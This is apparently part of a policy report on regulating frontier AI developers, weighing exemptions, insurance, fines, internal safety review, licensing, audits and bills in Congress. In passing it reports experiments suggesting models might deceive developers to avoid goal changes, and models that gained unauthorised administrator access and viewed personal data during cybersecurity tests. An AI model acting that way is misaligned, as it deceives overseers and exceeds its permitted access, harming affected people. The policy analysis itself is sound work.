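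Trout is more hopeful about a specialised insurer that covers only a few major developers and only for catastrophes. Such an insurer would have a lot of its own money at risk and could afford to hire experts. But Trout accepts that this market is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy the cover. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a GovAI paper, suggests that catastrophic cover may also need government backing. Neither proposal helps the case for exemption now, because developers do not have this insurance.

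### Fines, reputation and competition

The fines in California's SB 53 give large developers almost no additional incentive to comply. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in about every ten and a half minutes at $50 billion a year. A hundred maximum fines would add up to less than 18 hours of revenue. Bad publicity from a court case would probably worry the company more.

Reputation gives developers a strong incentive to fix faults that customers notice. Chatbots that invent facts put off banks and other cautious buyers, and Trout expects a company that solved this to gain a large advantage. The incentive is weaker for rare disasters, because a customer cannot tell which developer has cut the chance of one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A disaster would also damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power's. Each developer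 would bear only part of that damage, so it has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

Competition can make this worse. Trout mentions reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release, and that OpenAI disbanded the team working on how to control superhuman AI. In a survey Trout cites, 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be given higher priority. The survey measures opinion and can't establish how much spending would be enough, but these researchers know the field well.

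Anthropic has described the same pressure to investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's warning that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company also has $750 billion in computing commitments, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, which makes a delay more expensive.

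Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). This is good evidence that commercial pressure does not always stop a developer from slowing down. But the company also asked for mandatory checks on AI, which suggests it does not expect every developer to show the same restraint voluntarily.

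### What developers know about their models

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They can test a model months before its release, examine its training data and read logs of what it does inside the company. Outsiders see what the developer chooses to share, and Kierans and colleagues find that many AI companies' practices are too opaque for others to easily verify their safety claims.

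A developer can know more about its model than anyone else and still not know whether the model is safe. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a beam and compare it with the beam's strength. AI developers have no such settled method for showing that a model will not deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. They can run tests, but a model may behave differently after release, and testers may miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find.

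Researchers also disagree about what some of the tests mean. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) mentions early experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers dispute whether models would do this outside the laboratory.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that these models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic says much the same in its share filing, and adds that AI agents may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found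 no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. That is reassuring about the models' behaviour, but there is less reason to trust the company's knowledge of it, since Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incident in which one of its models acted against a real system.

The lack of a settled method also weakens the case for government rules. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that officials would have as much trouble as insurers choosing the right safeguards, so they favour collecting reports on incidents and safeguards first. This is a sound reason to let developers choose their own methods for now, but not to let them decide how much risk the public must accept, because technical expertise cannot settle that question.

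### Whether safety staff can block a release

If Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a release, the officer can block it, but other safety staff can only advise. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The person who can overrule the safety staff is therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success.

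Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show that more work is needed, and that doing so could harm its competitive position. It has done so before, but nobody outside the company can require it to do so again.

These companies do have one advantage over Columbia Gas, whose reviewers did not realise that the plan was dangerous. AI developers discuss catastrophic risk openly and employ people to look for it. Their researchers are also hard to replace, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements. If enough of them objected to a release, managers would have to listen.

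In the best-known case, employees used this power against their own board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees threatened to resign unless the board stepped down, and Altman was back within days. The board had the formal authority to remove him but could not make its decision last. Employees with that much influence could stop a dangerous release or prevent a board from stopping one.

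A single employee has far less power. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The warning reached the public, but a resignation also removes a critic from the company's reviews. By contrast, where the law requires an engineer's seal, a project cannot go ahead until a licensed engineer agrees to take responsibility for it.

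Internal review can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, which found that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, companies and officials followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". They worry that the same could happen when AI companies use powerful models internally for long periods, because regulators cannot see that work.

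### Whether governments could step in

Three government bodies do most of the official testing and oversight of frontier models in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Only the European one has a legal right to examine a model.

| Body | Funding or staff | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Voluntary agreements with five developers | None of its own |
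| AI Security Institute (UK) | £100 million announced in 2023, for the taskforce that became the institute | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| European AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work on AI | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

OpenAI now earns $10 million in less than two hours. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the American government is short of technical expertise and regulatory capacity in this field. But a small team can achieve a lot if a company cooperates, as METR did in about eleven weeks at Anthropic. An official body with a legal right to the same evidence would not need the company's permission to act on it.

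The European Union comes closest to meeting the supervision premise. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers are too new for anyone to know how firmly the Commission will use them.

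In June 2026, the US government showed that it could block access to a model by using export controls against Anthropic. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company was already in a bitter dispute with the Department of War over military use of its models. While Anthropic's technical staff argued against the controls in Washington, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was publicly celebrating the department's decision to expel the company. Without published criteria for a safe model, outsiders could not easily tell how much safety concerns had motivated the controls.

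American officials are in a weaker position with frontier AI than the FAA was with the Boeing 737 MAX, because they lack information and also have no regular power to stop a release on safety grounds. British officials have more experience testing models, but they too rely on the developers' consent.

### How far the comparison with engineering goes

The case for exempting AI developers is weaker than the case for exempting manufacturers, because manufacturers usually have other rules to follow. An exempt engineer who designs a car or an electrical appliance still has to meet product standards, and decades of lawsuits have shown what courts consider careless. Much of this protection remains if a state removes the licence requirement, but in frontier AI most of the protection comes from the developer's own framework.

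Courts have begun to hear many more AI cases, but few concern catastrophic risk. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Carrier Management. Patent and copyright claims made up nearly a quarter of them, and another tenth concerned privacy and the misuse of personal data. Developers can learn little from these cases about what a court would expect them to do to keep a model under control.

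AI failures may also spread further than factory accidents. Thousands of organisations may rely on the same model, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that one incident could therefore harm many of them at once. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, since every aircraft used the same software. Authorities could ground them all, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it.

In other ways frontier AI should be easier to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. One practical argument for an exemption, that no agency could examine every design from thousands of factories, is reasonable but hardly applies to ten well-known companies.

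The best argument for waiting is that early rules may lock in the wrong method, which was also Congress's reason for delaying rules on private spaceflight. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a good example in California's failed bill SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This was a reasonable measure of a model's power, but it was already going out of date. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

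One proposed solution is to regulate the company instead of the model, for instance by covering every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, because their products also change quickly. This example supports caution about technical rules but not an exemption, because officials can demand evidence from a company without prescribing a design.

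Some writers think comparisons with older industries can mislead. Kierans and colleagues cite Kapoor's objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which are under centralised control, have clear physical limits and cause distinct catastrophic events. They accept the objection but think it does not apply to nuclear power stations, which, like AI, can cause more harm than their operators could pay for. But they acknowledge that the causes and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident.

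A similar objection applies to the comparison with engineering. When the Hyatt Regency walkways fell, investigators could examine the broken connection and calculate how much weight it should have held. The cause of an AI failure may be much harder to find, and the same model may be safe when one person uses it and dangerous when another does. Schwarcz and Wolff's comparison with cybersecurity fits these problems better, because attackers adapt to new defences and companies often keep incidents secret.

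Some engineering methods still seem to work for AI. Kierans and colleagues describe research in which Rismani and others applied failure modes and effects analysis to machine learning. The NTSB had recommended this method to gas companies after the Merrimack Valley explosions. The analysis revealed hazards, but the researchers concluded that developers would also have to keep monitoring their systems after release. Users keep finding new things to do with a model, whereas a bridge stays much the same after an engineer seals the plans.

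## Alternatives to relying on the developer: licensed engineers, outside audits and government standards

A legislature that rejects the argument for exemption could instead hold individual engineers accountable for AI models, require companies to write better safety plans, require outsiders to check those plans, or set the safety standard itself. Other industries have tried versions of all four.

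### Licensing AI engineers

In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed that the law let only licensed people build AI. A new body of AI engineers would set the degrees, examinations and experience required for a licence, and write binding codes of conduct and technical guidelines. It could fine engineers who broke them or take away their licences. People harmed by an engineer's bad decision could sue that engineer for malpractice.

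Sharma's proposal does not rely on a company's internal review. Unlike most safety staff today, a licensed engineer could refuse to meet a deadline that left no time for safety checks, and a company that forced the engineer to break the profession's standards would risk a lawsuit. Sharma compares this to a hospital, where administrators control the budget but cannot make doctors commit malpractice to save money. The proposal also relies less on the company's own incentive to be safe, because engineers who broke the standards would risk their livelihoods. Sharma still accepts that insiders know the most, and points out that a statute can require companies to test their models, but experts are better at telling thorough tests from perfunctory ones.

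NSPE similarly says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It is unclear how this applies to a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to write emails and another to help run a waterworks. NSPE lists energy, water, healthcare and transport among the critical areas, so it may be thinking more of the people who deploy AI there than of the model's developer.

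Malpractice law judges engineers by their profession's own customs. Sharma presents this as a benefit to engineers, but it is also a drawback, because in an ordinary negligence case a court can find that a whole industry was careless, as it did with the tugboats that had no radios. If AI engineers adopted lax customs, people harmed by a model might find it harder to win in court than they do now. A legislature could avoid this by leaving the company's ordinary liability in place.

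The main objection to licensing is that nobody has agreed on what a competent AI engineer must do. Sharma replies that other professions started with crude rules against the worst practices and refined them over time. Sharma adds that some people already build models without understanding the statistics involved. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of the idea but doubted that it was feasible. The history of software engineering partly supports that doubt.

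### What happened to the software engineering licence

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, opposed licensing. It argued that the field did not yet know enough for a licence to assure the public that software was safe.

NCEES did not offer a licensing exam in software engineering until 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019.

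The examination failed partly because of the industrial exemption. Texas exempts employees who work on products their own company makes, and few customers asked for a licensed programmer, so hardly anyone had a reason to get the licence. The failure therefore does not show whether licensed programmers write better software. But ACM's objection was also reasonable, because an examination needs a settled body of knowledge. An examination on frontier AI would go out of date much faster than one on software in 2013.

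### Whether existing exemptions would cover AI companies

If a state added AI to its list of licensed engineering fields without changing its industrial exemption, the exemption might excuse most of the people the licence was meant for. California matters most, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Its exemption, section 6747 of the Business and Professions Code, fits the staff of an AI developer well, since it covers employees of any "research and development, or other industrial corporation" for work on the company's products, systems or services, except in civil engineering.

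The Massachusetts clause also names research and development. Florida's clause is less certain to apply, since a court would have to decide whether a model is a "manufactured product". Ontario's exception probably would not apply, because it covers only production machinery.

A legislature that wanted licensed AI engineers would therefore also have to narrow the exemption, as Massachusetts did for dangerous gas work in 2018. It could follow that law in requiring a licence only from the person in responsible charge of risky work. For example, one licensed engineer might have to seal the evidence that a model is safe enough to release. This would need far fewer licences than Sharma's plan, and the legislature would not have to define what it means to "build AI".

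But responsible charge is difficult to exercise when AI systems do much of the research. The advocacy group ARI has proposed a test for human oversight that would also suit licensed engineers. The test is whether people can and do step in before an AI system's work goes into wider use, and whether that work arrives slowly enough for someone to assess it properly. An engineer who sealed a release without meeting that test would be sealing unsupervised work, which Florida already forbids.

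### Requiring better safety plans

State AI laws already require developers to write safety plans, and a legislature could set stricter requirements for those plans. It would still rely on the developer's knowledge, but would no longer rely on liability alone to make the developer use it.

There is some evidence that compulsory planning works. Fourteen states had passed laws requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, without setting a target for the reduction. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the environmental economist Lori Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared the changes in states with and without these laws. This design accounts for national trends and for lasting differences between plants.

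Plants covered by the laws cut their reported toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the plants had made the cheap improvements first.

The true effect may have been smaller, because the plants reported their own releases. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that as much as 40 per cent of the reported decline might reflect plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold. The result is also hard to apply to AI. A factory manager can weigh the chemicals and see whether the plan is working, while an AI developer may have a bad plan for years before anything goes wrong.

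Coglianese and Crum favour this approach for AI partly because the technology changes so quickly that a fixed rule would soon block useful products or miss new dangers. But officials would still have no agreed definition of good management to judge the plans by.

More specific plans would help. ARI would require each developer to explain why its tests are good enough, define its thresholds by test results or the model's behaviour, and say when it will notify the government. An inspector could then check whether a model had crossed a threshold. But if the law only required a plan, the developer would still choose the thresholds.

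### Private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for outsiders in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their system would work in four steps:

1. The government sets a result that it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private companies as regulators, which design their own rules and tests to achieve the result.
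3. Each AI developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Under this system, oversight would no longer depend on internal review, and the government would need less expertise of its own. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, reports that states are already setting up limited versions of this market. Companies can join them voluntarily, and they cover risks such as chatbots that might encourage teenagers to harm themselves. The piece argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for participation to be optional.

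Developers might hire whichever regulator asks the least of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that such a regulator would lose its licence to prevent this. The threat is credible if officials can measure the results, as they can with accidents involving self-driving cars. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lenient regulator's clients may have the same perfect record as a strict one's for years.

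### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to have their pollution audited every year, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements.

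Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Those working under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories they audited also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much random assignment contributed by itself. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal. They would be harder to arrange for AI because, while a second person can measure the same chimney, experts may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous.

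Proposals for AI audits include similar protections. In ARI's plan, developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and auditors would have to rotate. The plan would also cap the share of an auditor's income that could come from one developer. This cap would be difficult to set in such a small industry. An auditor whose income came equally from five developers would get 20 per cent from each, so a 10 per cent cap would force it to find other work. ARI's plan would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

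Anthropic (2026) suggests some of the same remedies in its Advanced AI Framework. It warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would see the full risk report and the most capable models, and would publish their own view of the risk.

### ARI's government standards

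ARI's August 2026 blueprint would go further and have the government decide how safe is safe enough. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would still write their own frameworks, but each framework would have to meet federal minimum standards on five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
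- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- models that act against their developers' intentions or escape their control

Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would judge both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Some would form a standing team for each company, as the Federal Reserve has for the largest banks. If a good market in private auditors develops, they could take over much of the work of checking compliance. ARI would never let them judge adequacy, because that amounts to deciding how much risk the public should bear.

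Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and within four business days of any major change. In an emergency, senior officials could order an immediate halt to the development or use of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Under this plan, the public would no longer depend on the developer's incentives or internal review, and the government would supervise developers regularly instead of holding its powers in reserve. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise. They would still advise on the standards but would not write them.

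Under ARI's blueprint, the standards could never be lowered, but a particular technical requirement could be relaxed if the public remained at least as safe as before. This rule may be hard to apply, because officials would need to measure how safe the public is, and nobody can yet do that reliably for most of the five risks. A requirement that turned out to be useless could therefore be difficult to remove, though the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

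### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Federal safety standards | Who tests the models | Power over release |
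|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | None that are binding | Private verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Set through the approval process | Private verification organisations | Government must approve each advanced model first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can block a model it finds unacceptably dangerous |

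Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for that version. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, drops that restriction.

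The July version also defined a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed it. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to hire a licensed verifier to make that judgement. Suppose a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for an expected loss of $10 billion. A verifier who expected $20 billion of benefits could approve it, even if most of the benefits went to the developer and its customers. A private company hired by the developer would thus have made the judgement that ARI reserves for the government.

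The fines were much larger than California's. A developer could have owed up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million for one that lasted a year. The maximum for defying an emergency order was $10 million a day, about 7 per cent of daily revenue for a company that earns as much as OpenAI.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), comes closest to requiring a licence for each model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

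They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would strengthen developers' incentive to make their models safe, as well as supervision. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

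Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy puts more weight on clear rules and "an outside set of eyes".

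The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had before. At that pace, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. All three bills will lapse if they are unfinished when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

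### What the developers propose

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published plans for federal legislation. Anthropic's June framework would require an independent evaluation of each large developer's risk assessments within six months of the law passing. Its options for blocking or deterring unsafe models include fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

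Anthropic also suggests an option under which the agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if either of them had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but if a qualified evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, officials who disagreed could not intervene. Anthropic presents this as one choice among several and says lawmakers could begin with a lighter system and strengthen it later.

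In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies".

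Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stricter plan the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It opposes a general pause but calls for risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles, including evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under this limit, a developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

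Another plan, apparently OpenAI's, would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Models would therefore be released by default if CAISI had too few staff to test them in time. The FAA's shortage of engineers during the 737 MAX's certification suggests that this is a serious risk.

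### Would regulation serve the largest companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies support rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. It deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic would help shape the rules for its own market. Amodei acknowledged in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that people had accused the company of this before.

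Most of the proposals answer part of the charge by covering only very large developers. A start-up that had spent $20 million on training would fall outside ARI's plan. A company just below the threshold might still hesitate to grow past it. The speed limit is harder to judge, because it would slow the leading company most at first but could protect that company's lead if every rival had to wait too.

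Company licences favour established firms. Sharma sees individual licences as a way around this problem, because an engineer can take a personal licence to a new firm. But engineers could use a licensing body to keep newcomers out of their profession.

Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. CyberScoop reports that industry figures and advisers including Sacks lobbied against a draft of the June 2026 executive order on AI. The final order cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to a maximum of 30. AI policy can therefore suit the industry even in a country with no AI regulator.

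### Slow rules and scarce experts

Rules may arrive too late or address the wrong danger. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. Even a simple rule can take years, as the rule on certifying gas construction plans has.

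Lawmakers can deal with some of this by putting the duty to provide evidence in the statute and leaving the technical tests to the regulator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write the main rules. ARI and the sponsors of all three bills also want emergency powers, which would let officials act before a detailed standard exists.

Emergency powers are useful only if someone in government notices the emergency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on LessWrong, criticises the July bill for doing little to set up the body that would run the system. ARI wants dedicated funding and special authority to pay higher salaries, but expects that even then the government could not continuously examine every developer if the industry grew.

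The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers for now and suggests that government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private audit market built from scratch. Private auditors would not add to the number of experts, since they would hire from the same small pool as the government and the developers.

### Political misuse

A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. This has been a practical concern since June 2026, when the administration restricted Anthropic's models during a separate dispute with the company. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the practice of asking the government before releasing a model became formal in July, when the administration approved the wide release of GPT-5.6.

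The administration used this power without any AI licensing law, so the remedy need not be to remove it. Several of the proposals would restrict it instead. The July FRONTIER Act would have let federal officials restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The government would have had to state its reasons, justify them at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and drop the order once the danger had passed. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and letting developers challenge its decisions quickly in court.

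These limits work better if the government has published a safety standard, because a judge can compare the decision with that standard. They would not help much if officials refused to block a friendly company's dangerous model, since developers have no reason to appeal an approval. In that case, the best protection is probably to let states enforce their own stricter laws, as the revised bills still do.
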